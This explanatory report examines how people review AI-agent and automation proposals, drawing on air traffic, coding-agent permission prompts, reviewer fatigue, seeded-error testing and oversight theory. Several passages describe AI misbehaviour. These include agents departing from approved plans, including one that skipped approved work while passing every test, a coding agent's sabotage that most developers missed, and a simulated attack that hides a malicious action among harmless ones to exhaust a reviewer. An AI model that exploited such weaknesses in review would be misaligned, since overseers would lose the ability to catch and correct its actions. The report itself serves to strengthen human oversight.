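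If the display and the advice use the same data, both can be wrong in the same way. Borst, Bijsterbosch and colleagues (2017), in *Ecological interface design*, tested this with position reports that placed one aircraft 7.5 miles behind its true position. The display's triangle for that aircraft moves with the false position and can leave a gap that looks safe. The software recommends a turn into the gap, and the display seems to confirm it. A reviewer can detect the error only by noticing that the triangle no longer points at the aircraft's position on the radar.

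Sixteen students and staff from a Dutch aerospace department, none of them professional controllers, reviewed advice in a simulation where some of the aircraft data was false. All had the solution space display, and half could also click on a triangle to highlight the aircraft that caused it, or point at an aircraft to highlight its triangle. In complex traffic, those with these links were significantly better at explaining which aircraft had false data and why. But they did not reject significantly more of the wrong advice, and both groups often accepted it.

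One reason participants accepted bad advice was that the simulation let them steer an aircraft by hand only after it had received an advisory. Many accepted the advice just to clear it before steering the aircraft themselves. The "accept" button was also above the "reject" button. A log would record these responses as approvals of bad advice, even when the participant immediately replaced it. Because every participant had the display, the experiment doesn't show whether it is better than an ordinary radar screen.

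A display like this should help people tell good advice from bad. That may mean they accept less advice, as some controllers in MAHALO did when they had more information. A fair test has to count responses to right and wrong advice separately, as *Engaging with AI* (2025) did. In that study, showing the AI's confidence helped people follow it when it was right and resist it when it was wrong, while detailed reasons did little to change how much they relied on it.

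### Showing what an action will do

In the branch deletion example, the prompt shows a one-line command. A more useful prompt might show that the command will delete 14 branches from the team's server, including three that colleagues changed this week (the numbers are invented). The programmer could then compare the effect with what they meant, without working it out from the command.

Users say they want this kind of information. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* cared whether an action matched their intention and whether they could undo it. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), almost all the students were dissatisfied when an agent sent an email without showing it to them first. Both findings are about opinions, though, and people who like a preview may still approve a bad email.

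Hossain and colleagues tested whether such displays change decisions. They gave each of four groups of 20 volunteers a different prompt:

| Display | What it added |
|---|---|
| Conventional | Nothing |
| Action details | The specifics of the request |
| Log | Those details, the rules that applied, and earlier steps in order of time |
| Consequences | The same facts as the log, organised to show what the steps added up to |

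Volunteers with the more informative displays caught more unsafe actions than those with the conventional prompt. The log and consequences displays contained identical facts, so comparing them isolates the effect of organisation. In the invoice scenario, for example, a reviewer could use either display to discover that the file came from raw invoices, but with the log they would have to connect the steps themselves.

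Plain descriptions alone don't ensure that reviewers catch actions that go beyond the task. In Yan's experiment, every prompt described the action in ordinary language, including the recipient, the amount of money or the data involved. People who had to approve every action still approved about 40% of the ones that went beyond the task. They could see that the agent was about to buy a $25 lounge pass, but they had to remember that nobody had asked for one.

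The software also has to describe the effects correctly. Yan separately tested an AI model that labelled tools by what they could do, such as deleting something or spending money. If a user had banned one of these categories, the labels would have let through 14% of the tools in it and wrongly blocked 4% of the others. Referring uncertain cases to the user changed those figures to 11% and 7%. A false label could make a dangerous command look harmless, so a prompt that describes the effects should still show the command itself.

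### Approving a plan instead of each step

Asking once for approval of a plan reduces interruptions and lets the reviewer consider the job as a whole. This helps only if the reviewer reads the plan. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, but that doesn't show that most users read them. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners before building their system. Six skimmed plans, limited their reading time or clicked through. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they expected to check the result or could reverse it. One said that after repeated confirmations they had learned to press "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

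A careful reader can approve a sound plan and the agent can still take a bad step. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,991 agent runs in which agents often departed from the plans they were given. In their own experiment, one agent stopped after the server-side work and left out the web and mobile changes in the approved plan, yet its code passed every test.

Checking more often has drawbacks too. Participants in *When Should Users Check?* (2025) wanted more chances to confirm an agent's work than a single check at the end, but one said of checking every step, "I'd rather do it myself." *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025) found that reviewing intermediate steps could help people in difficult tasks where the AI's advice was misleading. But when people made their own mistakes in those steps, they could rely too little on good advice.

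A reasonable compromise is for the user to approve the plan once and for the system to ask again before any step that departs from it or can't be undone. Approving a plan then wouldn't authorize a deletion that the plan never mentioned. The second check probably needs to be more than another routine prompt, since plans helped Chen and colleagues' participants more with preventing bad actions than with stopping them.

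### Forming a view before seeing the proposal

If reviewers miss errors because they have no view of their own to compare with the plan, an interface could help them form one. Before showing the machine's answer, it could ask the controller which aircraft to move, or the programmer which branches to remove. *ReviseMate* (2025) describes this as a promising way to reduce overreliance on AI, but does not test it.

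*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), the closest experiment, tested questions shown after the plan. In July and August 2025, 214 people each reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or irrelevant extra steps. One group had to identify an assumption behind part of the plan, a second had to consider what would happen if the plan's most important step failed or changed, a third did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

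People who looked for assumptions missed the fewest errors. They missed significantly fewer than people who answered the "what if" question, but not significantly fewer than people who just clicked "Proceed". Participants nevertheless thought the "what if" question was more helpful, which is a good reason not to choose such features by how helpful users find them.

The statistics are also inconsistent. A further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks ranked the assumptions group last for accuracy. It also made the tasks with errors look easier than the tasks without, the opposite of the raw results. The researchers may have coded right and wrong answers backwards in that analysis. If so, it would favour the assumptions question. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is weak evidence for any of the questions.

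Asking for an independent view first could also increase false rejections, because a controller who has already chosen a turn may reject a safe alternative. If reviewers have to solve every problem themselves, the software saves little time. The method seems best suited to a small number of consequential decisions.

### What happens when time runs out

Management by consent blocks proposals that reviewers don't answer in time, while management by exception lets them through. Suppose reviewers answer a share *q* of proposals in time and catch a share *h* of the bad ones they answer. Consent then stops *qh* + (1 − *q*) of all bad proposals, and exception stops *qh*. If *q* is 90% and *h* is 60%, consent stops 64% of bad proposals and exception stops 54%, but consent also blocks the 10% of good proposals that nobody answers in time.

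Experiments have hardly tested this difference. In the study by Borst and colleagues, an advisory took effect after 30 seconds unless the participant rejected it, but participants answered every one in time. MUFASA's controllers also usually responded within their 15 seconds. People in short simulations are waiting for the next proposal, whereas a programmer may be away from the screen when one arrives.

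A deadline can affect review even when the reviewer meets it. In the NASA flight-crew study, solutions expired after 90 seconds, and 9 of the 12 pilots wanted more time for some conflicts. One told Ligda and colleagues, "I just went with the first one that worked." Another disliked a proposed descent and tried turning left and right instead, but then accepted the descent because time might be short.

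The safer default depends on what happens if nobody acts. A request to delete branches can safely lapse, but if a controller doesn't answer an advisory, the system needs to alert someone else or have a backup. For actions that are easy to reverse, Yan suggests giving the user a short countdown to cancel and an option to undo the action afterwards, though nobody in that study tried this.

### Rules that users write in advance

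Users can decide in advance what an agent may do instead of answering prompts one at a time. Yan's preregistered study, run in August 2026, tested whether this gives better protection. All 113 participants supervised the simulated day already described, in which 7 of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the task.

One group approved every action. For the second, an AI model allowed 8 harmless actions and referred the other 10 to the participant, including all 7 that went too far. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and accessing private information.

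| | Approve every action | AI model filters first | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Actions beyond the task that were blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average total time | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the smallest share of unwanted actions. After adjustment, their share was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who reviewed each action individually (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 points lower than the filtered group's, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The rules did not reliably save time over individual review once the time spent writing them was included.

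Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision until a prompt appeared. When prompted, they approved 133 of the 199 actions that went beyond the task. Only 15 more ran automatically under "allow" rules. A "never" rule for private information would have stopped two unwanted actions without blocking anything the task required, but only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

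It is unclear why people with rules approved so much. They don't seem to have rushed, as they spent about 9 seconds per prompt, compared with 8 for people who approved every action. They may have felt that the prompts themselves protected them. The rules also filtered out some actions that people felt strongly about, so the remaining actions would be more acceptable. That can't explain the overall result, though, because the 39.6% includes everything that "never" rules blocked.

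In the filtered group, the AI model removed so many harmless actions that 7 of the 10 remaining prompts concerned actions beyond the task. But people blocked no larger a share of those actions than when all 18 actions produced prompts. Fewer prompts may still help over a long day.

Yan recruited some extra people only for the group with rules, so the final comparison was not fully randomised. In the original random sample, which had just 16 people in that group, the gap between using rules and approving everything was even larger, at 25 points. Participants also had nothing real at stake. Narrower rules, such as a spending limit or a list of approved recipients, might have worked better than the four broad categories.

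People felt similarly in control under all three arrangements. A survey of user satisfaction would therefore have missed the difference in protection.

### Reviewing a finished run as a workflow

When an agent finishes a job, the user may have a long log and a result that looks right. Wu, Wang and colleagues (*From Review to Reuse*, 2026) tested a system that turns the log into a diagram of the agent's steps, with lines showing how data passed between them. Users can open a step to see its inputs and outputs, or run it again.

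Twenty people who used AI agents at least weekly reviewed completed jobs with and without the diagram. Each job contained an error, either by the agent or in the original instructions. Reviewers recognized that the job had gone wrong in 15 of 23 sessions with the diagram (65%) and 7 of 23 without it (30%).

The diagram was most useful when the error changed the diagram's shape. In one job, the instructions sent two groups of news articles to the wrong destinations, and five of six reviewers noticed with the diagram, compared with one of six without it. In another, the agent never wrote non-fiction books to a third spreadsheet, and the diagram showed this as a missing branch. The diagram helped less when the agent mistook a fictional place in a CV for a European one, because the sequence of steps looked normal. Three of six reviewers caught that error with the diagram and two of six without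 it.

Reviewers did best when they compared sources, such as the instructions and the output. They were right in 17 of 23 sessions when they did this, but in only 1 of 10 when they looked at the output alone. Careful people may be more likely to cross-check, so these figures don't prove that cross-checking made reviewers more accurate.

Every job contained an error, so someone who always answered "wrong" would have scored 100%. This means the experiment can't show whether the diagram also made people doubt good work. The results probably also show the diagrams at their best, because Wu and colleagues refined the software on the same jobs they used in the study. An AI model helps to draw each diagram, and on an unfamiliar job it might leave out the step that went wrong.

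This kind of review also comes too late to stop an action such as sending an email.

### Comparing the features

In this table, an asterisk marks an entry for which researchers measured only acceptance or opinion.

| Feature | Effect on catch rate | Effect on time | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the proposal | Unknown. Pilots objected to fewer sound solutions* | Plan review took 18 minutes instead of 8 | Weak: no seeded errors |
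| Solution space display | Unknown for the display itself. Added links improved diagnosis in complex traffic, but not rejections | No consistent effect from the links | Weak: 16 people, no professional controllers |
| Showing effects | Higher with more informative prompts | Probably longer, with more to read | Moderate: a controlled experiment, but half the actions were unsafe |
| Preview before sending | Unknown. Users wanted one* | Unknown | Very weak |
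| Approving a whole plan | Fewer problematic actions, but less improvement in stopping them | Fewer interruptions | Weak for catching bad steps |
| Own view before the proposal | Untested. Questions asked afterwards had no clear benefit over none | Unknown. Questions did not raise reported workload* | Very weak |
| Time limit | Unknown, as few or no proposals expired | Most pilots wanted longer for some conflicts* | Very weak |
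| User-written rules | Lower: 40%, compared with 60% for approving every action | No reliable saving | Moderate: preregistered, but not fully randomised |
| Diagram of a finished run | Higher: 65% instead of 30%, after the agent had acted | Unknown for review | Moderate to weak: 20 people, every run faulty |

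## How much review one person can do

A clearer prompt may shorten each check, but the reviewer still has only 60 minutes in an hour. Utilisation is the share of a reviewer's time that the arriving work takes up:

utilisation = proposals per hour × hours needed for a proper check

If 60 proposals arrive in an hour and each takes 45 seconds to review, the reviewer has 45 minutes of work, a utilisation of 75%.

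If arrivals double to 120 an hour, proper checks would take 90 minutes, or 150% of the time available. A reviewer who can't get help or make the work wait can only shorten each check. Checks of 30 seconds would fill the whole hour, and checks of 22.5 seconds would bring the work back down to 45 minutes. For the branch deletion, suppose the programmer needs 15 seconds each to read the command, find out which branches match the pattern, and compare them with the original request. Cutting that check in half probably means skipping the comparison.

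A manager who measures how busy the reviewer is would see 75% both before and after the workload doubled. The calculation therefore has to use the time a proper check takes, measured when the reviewer isn't in a hurry.

Proposals arrive unevenly, so waits can be long even when utilisation is below 100%. In a standard queueing model, where arrivals are random and the length of a check varies widely, the average wait before a check begins is *s* × *u*/(1 − *u*), where *s* is the average length of a check and *u* is the utilisation. At 60 proposals an hour, the wait is 45 × 3 = 135 seconds. At 72 an hour, utilisation is 90% and the wait is 405 seconds, so 20% more work triples the wait. A wait of nearly seven minutes would take up most of the warning time that NASA's controllers usually had when they asked for a solution. A coding agent waiting for an answer sends no more prompts, so its queue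 can't grow in the same way, but the user may still hurry to get it moving.

### Supervising several vehicles

Researchers who study drones and other remotely supervised vehicles have tried to find out how busy an operator can be before performance suffers. Lee, Kolling and Lewis, in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization*, describe the work behind a common rule of thumb that puts the limit at 70% utilisation, meaning the operator is busy 70% of the time. In air traffic simulations that Schmidt published in 1978, delays rose rapidly as utilisation went from 65% to 75%. In 2007, Cummings and Guerlain reported an experiment in which 42 US Navy personnel redirected 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles to urgent targets. Performance fell significantly when operators were busy more than 70% of the time, and people with 16 missiles did worse on three measures.

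Lee and colleagues' own experiment, published in 2011, gives less reason to think that 70% is a sharp limit. They asked 28 people with no air traffic experience to set the speeds of simulated aircraft, in bursts of work separated by breaks of 8 to 30 seconds. In the line they fitted to the results, the error rate rises steadily from about 28% of decisions at 33% utilisation to about 36% at 90%. But they calculated utilisation from the start of the latest break, so it rose automatically the longer a person worked. The extra errors could therefore come from time without a break instead of from the amount of work.

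Another approach is to estimate how many vehicles one person can handle. The basic formula is *N*/*I* + 1, where *N* is how long a vehicle can run without attention and *I* is how long the operator takes to deal with it. If a drone can fly alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one person can handle ten drones. This assumes that the operator notices every problem immediately and that no two drones need help at the same time.

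*Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) adds waiting time, *W*, to the formula, making it *N*/(*I* + *W*) + 1. If each drone in the example waits an average of two minutes, capacity drops from ten drones to four. In the paper's simulation, where operators supervised four drones attacking targets, including waiting time cut predicted capacity by up to 67%. Most of the delay came from operators not realising that a drone needed them. Under management by exception, operators had fewer requests to deal with, but the delay in noticing problems still cut predicted capacity by 36%. A permission prompt avoids the delay in noticing by alerting the programmer, but a programmer who has turned the prompts off has to notice problems unaided.

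The number of vehicles also depends heavily on the job. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (2016) concludes that an experienced operator can supervise up to 15 drones when the task is only to monitor their technical health. Brinkmann reports in the magazine Aerospace America that researchers on NASA tests thought more than four aircraft per person would be problematic. One of them said the number depends on what the operator has to do. For the same reason, "one person can supervise five agents" means little unless we know how often the agents ask for approval and how long a proper check takes.

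### Turan's model of a tiring reviewer

Utilisation treats every hour alike, so it doesn't show what happens to a reviewer's performance as reviews add up. Turan modelled this in June 2026. The model's reviewer is perfectly reliable up to a capacity of *C* reviews and then deteriorates. For review number *n*, the chance of catching a dangerous action is:

*r* = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

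With *C* = 25, the reviewer catches every problem in the first 25 reviews. The chance of catching one then drops by 2 percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20% at the 65th, where it stays.

Turan applied this to the 125 coding-agent actions described earlier, 83 of which he had labelled as needing approval or a block. An automatic filter gave each action a risk score. Actions above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer, and the rest ran without review. Turan then looked for the threshold that let the fewest dangerous actions through:

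| Reviewer's capacity, *C* | Best share to send for review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if everything is sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action to the reviewer works less well than filtering first, because harmless actions use up attention the reviewer needs for dangerous ones. With *C* = 25, the reviewer has a 20% chance of catching a dangerous action that comes 66th. If the filter had removed 30 harmless actions before it, it would have come 36th, and the chance would have been 78%.

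Turan assumed this fatigue curve rather than measuring it in people, and the finding that reviewing everything is worse follows largely from that assumption. The high percentages of dangerous actions let through come from a weak filter working on deliberately hard cases, so they don't predict what would happen in ordinary use. The model's reviewer never recovers, even after a break, but in Lee and colleagues' experiment errors did not build up from one short work period to the next. The model also overstates how accurate reviewers are when fresh. Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session.

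Turan used the model to simulate an attacker who exploits a tired reviewer by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. If the filter sends 88% of harmless actions to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions are enough to give the attack a 40% chance of success. If the filter sends only 26%, the attack is harder but still possible. It fails until there are about 100 harmless actions, and then its chance of success starts to rise.

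### Breaks and rotation

Airport baggage screening provides some of the measurements that Turan's model lacks. European rules limit continuous screening to 20 minutes, after which screeners take a 10-minute break or rotate to another task. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues say in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (2023) that the limit was probably based on vigilance studies and did not come from research on X-ray screening.

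A four-month study at an international airport tested longer screening sessions. One group of 22 screeners could work for up to 60 minutes, while 19 others kept to the usual limit. Sessions averaged 35 minutes in the first group and 21 in the second, and both groups caught about 86% of the seeded threats. Within the longer sessions, the catch rate stayed steady when the workload was low or average. When the workload was high, screeners caught fewer threats as the session went on. They also worked faster and sent fewer bags to be searched by hand, which looks more like a growing reluctance to flag bags than a reduced ability to spot threats.

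Buser and colleagues describe a similar result from a 2016 study by Meuter and Lacherez. When screeners checked more than 5.4 images a minute, the catch rate fell from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30. The catch rate did not fall when they checked images more slowly.

These results suggest that limiting how fast people review may matter more than limiting how long they review. But the 2023 study measured workload by how many images a screener reviewed per minute, so screeners who chose to hurry also counted as having a high workload. Screeners could also stop when they felt tired, which may have hidden some of the effects of fatigue.

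Breaks may be worthwhile even if they don't raise the catch rate. Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020) had screeners do a 60-minute simulated task, either without stopping or with a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes of screening. Performance did not fall in either group, but those who worked without breaks reported more distress.

*Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* reports that performance mostly improved the longer people had been reading mammograms. The researchers point out that a mammogram stays on the screen for as long as the reader needs, while a signal in a traditional vigilance experiment may vanish. A permission prompt also stays on the screen, so someone reviewing an agent's actions might not tire as radar research would suggest, provided they have time to look.

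### Too little work

A reviewer with very little to do can also make poor decisions. In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), 24 people watched three to nine simulated automated vehicles driving through a suburb. They only had to identify vehicles that needed help and hand them over to someone else. They monitored best with five to seven vehicles and could manage nine for a short time. With only three, they tended to micromanage and handed over vehicles that didn't need help.

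In approval terms, underworked supervisors rejected too many good proposals. This problem differs from the fading attention in the brain recordings described earlier, and an organisation that counted only missed errors would overlook it. Needless interventions also create work for the people who receive them.

Giving people more control over their work may help keep them engaged. In the 2023 airport trial, screeners in the longer sessions reported higher engagement than the others. Buser and colleagues suggest this was partly because those screeners could decide when to stop, though they may also have felt more involved in the research. Rotation can also help by replacing part of a quiet shift with a more active task.

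### Help that appears only when a controller needs it

A system could help controllers only when they seem to be in difficulty, instead of giving them the same help all day. IJtsma, Borst and colleagues (2022) tested this at Delft University of Technology in *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support*. Their software counted decisions that created new conflicts between aircraft and began offering advisories after one, two or three of them, depending on the setting. The controller had 15 seconds to accept or reject each advisory before it took effect automatically.

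The analysis covered 16 students and staff, none of them professional controllers. They accepted about 85% of the advisories. With the most sensitive setting, they created fewer conflicts and triggered fewer urgent alerts than without advisories. But their workload ratings did not improve, and they became more frustrated.

Participants often created a conflict on purpose. They would turn one aircraft to solve an immediate problem, knowing that it now pointed towards another aircraft, and plan to turn it again later. The software treated this as a mistake and offered help that interfered with the plan. But the only loss of separation in the experiment happened after a participant rejected an advisory, so the participants' plans weren't always better.

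IJtsma and colleagues suggest that it may work better to help controllers make sense of the traffic and leave the decisions to them. Similarly, when someone reviewing an agent starts approving very quickly, the system might show which branches a command will delete, without recommending an answer. The experiment did not include wrong advisories, so it doesn't show whether such help makes people better at catching them.

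A system could also prompt reviewers to check more closely for a while after an agent makes a mistake. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's recent errors helped predict further ones in two collections of recorded runs, one with 78 coding sessions and 52 errors, the other with more than 9,000 decisions. However, the researchers call these analyses exploratory, and they tested their method for deciding when a person should take over only on synthetic data.

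### Running several coding agents at once

Programmers increasingly face the same problem as drone operators. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced developers at a Microsoft research organisation for *ParallelPilot*. The developers estimated that they did 45% of their coding with several AI sessions running at once, most commonly three. They had started doing this to use the time spent waiting for one agent to finish. One who ran five or six sessions described "pretty much always answering questions from the machine or trying to redirect".

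The interviewees often didn't notice that an agent had stalled or needed an answer, and lost track of which session was doing what. The same delays reduced the capacity of the drone operators Cummings and Mitchell studied.

Long and colleagues then built a tool that helps developers divide up work and shows which agents need attention. Sixteen developers used it for one 20-minute coding task and worked without it on another:

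| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents running at once, on average | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Small coding jobs finished per minute | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Agents they would be comfortable supervising in future | 2.6 | 4.0 |

With the tool, developers finished 63% more jobs per minute, but they did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. The experiment didn't require them to review the code. Suppose a proper review of each finished job took five minutes. At the rates in the table, an hour's finished work would need about 82 minutes of review without the tool and 134 with it. The tool makes it easier to run more agents, but it worsens the shortage of reviewing time unless it also shortens the reviews.

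Developers' confidence is a poor guide to how many agents they can supervise. Long and colleagues cite an experiment with more than 100 developers in which 94% failed to detect sabotage by a coding agent, most often because they barely reviewed the code.

### Seeded errors as a routine check

According to *Threat Image Projection*, a US Transportation Security Administration page archived in 2009, the agency runs the seeded X-ray tests described earlier every day as part of screeners' ordinary work. It uses the results to assess individual screeners and plan their training.

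Buser and colleagues analysed four years of results from a European airport where software added images of threats to some bag scans. Screeners pressed a button when they saw a threat and learned at once whether the software had added it. If it had, they checked the bag again without the added image, so the test did not let a real threat through. An organisation that seeds errors into an agent's proposals could likewise tell the reviewer the result after each seeded error and then show the agent's real proposal.

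The airport's experience also shows what can go wrong:

- Screeners caught a larger share of the seeded threats than of the real items that auditors tried to smuggle through, of which they found 79%. A catch rate measured with seeds may therefore be too optimistic.
- The catch rate for seeds rose over the four years. Screeners may have improved, but they may also have come to recognise the images, even though the airport replaced at least 10% of them each year.
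- Screeners may assume that a bag is safe once the software tells them that it did not add the threat they thought they saw. A reviewer could make the same mistake with an agent's proposal.

The organisers can reduce these problems by replacing seeds that nearly everyone catches and by occasionally sending a flawed request through the normal process, as the airport's auditors did.

### Setting a review quota

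An organisation can use seeded errors to decide how many proposals each reviewer should handle:

1. Decide what catch rate the work needs, based on how many bad proposals are likely and how much harm each could do.
2. Time careful reviewers when they are not in a hurry. If a proper check takes 45 seconds, 70% utilisation allows 56 proposals an hour, which is a reasonable upper limit to start from.
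3. Assign reviewers at random to different rates, such as 20, 40 and 60 proposals an hour, and seed a small share of errors at each rate. Use whole working sessions, so that any fall in performance has time to appear.
4. Calculate the catch rate and the false rejection rate at each pace, and choose the fastest pace that clearly meets the target.
5. Repeat the test when the agent, the interface or the type of work changes.

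Suppose the target is an 80% catch rate and the test gives these invented results:

| Proposals per hour | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88% | 3% |
| 40 | 85% | 2% |
| 60 | 71% | 1% |

The quota would be 40 an hour. With 300 seeds, the margin of error around 85% is about 4 percentage points, or somewhat more if the seeds are spread over only a few reviewers. If 3% of proposals are seeds, collecting 300 takes 10,000 proposals, or 250 hours of reviewing at this pace. A large team could do that in a week or two, but a small one would have to accept a rougher estimate and set a lower quota to be safe.

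The quota can do harm if the excess proposals run without review. If 60 arrive and the reviewer checks a random 40, the overall catch rate is 85% of two thirds, or 57%. A reviewer who hurried through all 60 would have caught 71%. There are four better ways to deal with the other 20.

The organisation can use a software filter to approve the proposals that look safest. In this example, the overall catch rate beats 71% only if the 20 proposals that skip review contain less than about 16% of the bad ones. Someone should audit a sample of those 20 to check this, because a weak filter can easily miss more. Anthropic's automatic classifier caught far more dangerous commands than its testers did, but a filter that works well on one company's work may not do so elsewhere.

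Restricting the agent can remove the need for some reviews. If it works on a separate copy of the code and has no permission to change the shared server, the programmer never has to judge whether it should delete the team's branches. This is somewhat less convenient, because a person has to delete them when that is necessary.

The work can also slow down. A programmer can run two agents instead of three, or let requests wait until there is time to read them. Aircraft can't wait in the same way, so air traffic managers have to act before a controller is overloaded, by limiting how many aircraft enter the sector.

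Finally, the organisation can add reviewers. Two people could handle 30 proposals each and stay well within the quota. But a second reviewer who doesn't know what the programmer asked for may need much longer than 45 seconds.

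## Whether fast approval meets legal and philosophical standards of oversight

By testing its quota, an organisation can estimate how many bad plans its reviewers stop. The estimate doesn't settle whether that is enough to count as oversight, a word that philosophers, lawyers and regulators use in different ways. Two cases illustrate the differences, and in both the person could have refused. In one, a controller accepts a suggested turn after five seconds, about the average in the MUFASA trials. In the other, a programmer who has already approved 49 prompts approves the deletion of the team's branches.

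### Authority and expertise

The case for calling both approvals oversight starts with the person's authority to approve or refuse. Nothing happens until they agree, so they decide the outcome and can be held accountable for it. Similarly, courts generally hold people to contracts they signed without reading, because a signature would mean little if signers could get out of a contract by admitting they hadn't read it.

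On this view, speed is not a defect, because much of expertise is the ability to judge quickly, as when a controller already has a turn in mind. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) give a more extreme example, in which someone supervising a factory robot sees that it is about to injure a worker and hits the stop button by reflex. They count this split-second response as a real decision.

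The example is about stopping a machine, though, and stopping one by mistake only loses some production. A reviewer who approves plans by reflex lets every bad one through.

Sterz and colleagues expect people who have to justify their conduct to try harder to inform themselves, but they add that someone who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful output pass. Refusing a permission prompt and explaining why is a small burden of the same kind.

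### Blame without control

A right to refuse gives little protection if the person rarely uses it on dangerous proposals. Anthropic's testers refused about 5% of the dangerous commands that came after 50 or more prompts, so about 95% would have run, compared with 100% if no approval had been required.

When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can take the blame despite having had little control over the failure, while the technology and its makers escape blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. If the shared branches disappear, for example, the programmer could be blamed because the log records that they clicked "Yes".

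The person blamed for a failure may never have felt in charge. In an experiment involving a drone crash, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. Organisations therefore may not be able to rely on a sense of responsibility to keep reviewers careful. However, the finding concerns how participants felt, not how many errors they caught.

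Ben Green studied 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that there is too little evidence that people can provide the oversight these policies call for, and that requiring it can lend legitimacy to flawed systems. According to *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, he proposes instead that institutions should have to justify and evaluate a system, then submit it to democratic review.

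Adding a reviewer could leave people worse off if it leads the developer to release a less safe agent. Suppose a developer would release an agent without a reviewer only if at most 2% of its proposals were bad, but accepts 4% because a person will review each one. The reviewer then has to catch half the bad proposals to restore the original level of safety. The break-even catch rate is 1 − p₀/p₁, where p₀ is the share of bad proposals the developer would accept without a reviewer and p₁ is the share it would accept with one. If reviewers caught 13.6% of bad proposals, as Anthropic's testers did overall, a 16% rise in bad proposals would cancel the benefit.

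The argument depends heavily on whether developers relax in this way, which is an empirical question. If nobody relies on the reviewer, catching 5% of dangerous commands is slightly better than catching none.

### Four conditions that an organisation can check

Sterz and colleagues take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and ask what a person needs in order to do that. They arrive at four conditions:

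- Causal power means being able to change what happens. A broken stop button doesn't provide it, and neither does the right to raise objections that everyone ignores.
- Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including that there is a risk and which action would reduce it.
- Self-control means being able to choose an action and carry it out. A person whose job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander lacks it.
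- Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk.

They argue that the first three together make a person morally responsible, which limits how much blame an approver deserves. A programmer who had no way of knowing that the branches were shared isn't morally responsible for deleting them, even if the log records their approval. But people can be responsible for their own ignorance. A programmer who stopped reading at the twentieth prompt and kept clicking chose to take a risk, much like a driver who sets off exhausted.

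Time matters on this account because it affects the other conditions. Sterz and colleagues point out that a few seconds may be too short to understand a warning, and that an override available for a split second may be impossible to use. This doesn't imply a general minimum time, because different decisions require different knowledge.

They also warn about conflicts between roles, such as when a hiring manager must both prevent unfairness and choose the best candidates. Someone using a coding agent has a similar conflict, because every refusal delays work they want finished. Air traffic controllers are also under pressure, but they don't have this conflict because their job is to keep aircraft apart.

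The conditions are deliberately vague about how much knowledge or power is enough, so a manager could decide that a reviewer who misses most errors meets all four. Seeded errors can test whether the combination works, and the conditions can then help explain a bad result. If reviewers miss a planted deletion only when the prompt doesn't list the affected branches, they probably lack knowledge. If they miss it even when the prompt does list them, the cause is more likely to be poor attention or motivation.

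### Whether the system responds to people's reasons

The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a wider test in their 2018 account of meaningful human control. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) summarises its two conditions. "Tracking" requires the system's behaviour to respond to people's reasons, and "tracing" requires that behaviour to lead back to a person who understood it and could influence it. The book's example of failure is a ration shop that used India's Aadhaar identity system. The system did not respond to the constitutional commitment to food, and no identifiable person bore effective responsibility when it denied someone rations.

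In the branch example, tracking had failed before the prompt appeared, because the programmer wanted to tidy one machine and the agent proposed to delete colleagues' work. A careful refusal would have repaired this, just as controllers in the FAA experiment avoided wrong-way altitudes. But an agent that reliably did what its user meant could satisfy tracking without asking for approval. Approval is only one means of control on this account, and tracing may lead to the engineers who set the agent's permissions instead of to the user.

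### Gates and switches

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish two roles that people often lump together as being "in the loop". Under management by consent, the system acts only after a person approves, and under management by exception, it acts unless a person intervenes.

Baum and Laux treat oversight in the legal sense as either present or absent. An overseer must be systematically prepared to monitor the process and intervene, and must be able to reduce its risks substantially. Someone who approves everything is a component of the process, and clicking "approve" isn't enough to make them its overseer. They conclude that a well-prepared person with a veto may give better protection than one who signs off every decision unread.

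Requiring approval before each action is still safer when the reviewer is absent, but otherwise the reviewer's preparation and attention probably matter more. One person can also have both the power to approve actions and the power to stop them. Baum and Laux warn that people who take part in a process can lose critical distance from it, and suggest having someone independent look for patterns across many decisions. An employer could do this by auditing a sample of approved commands.

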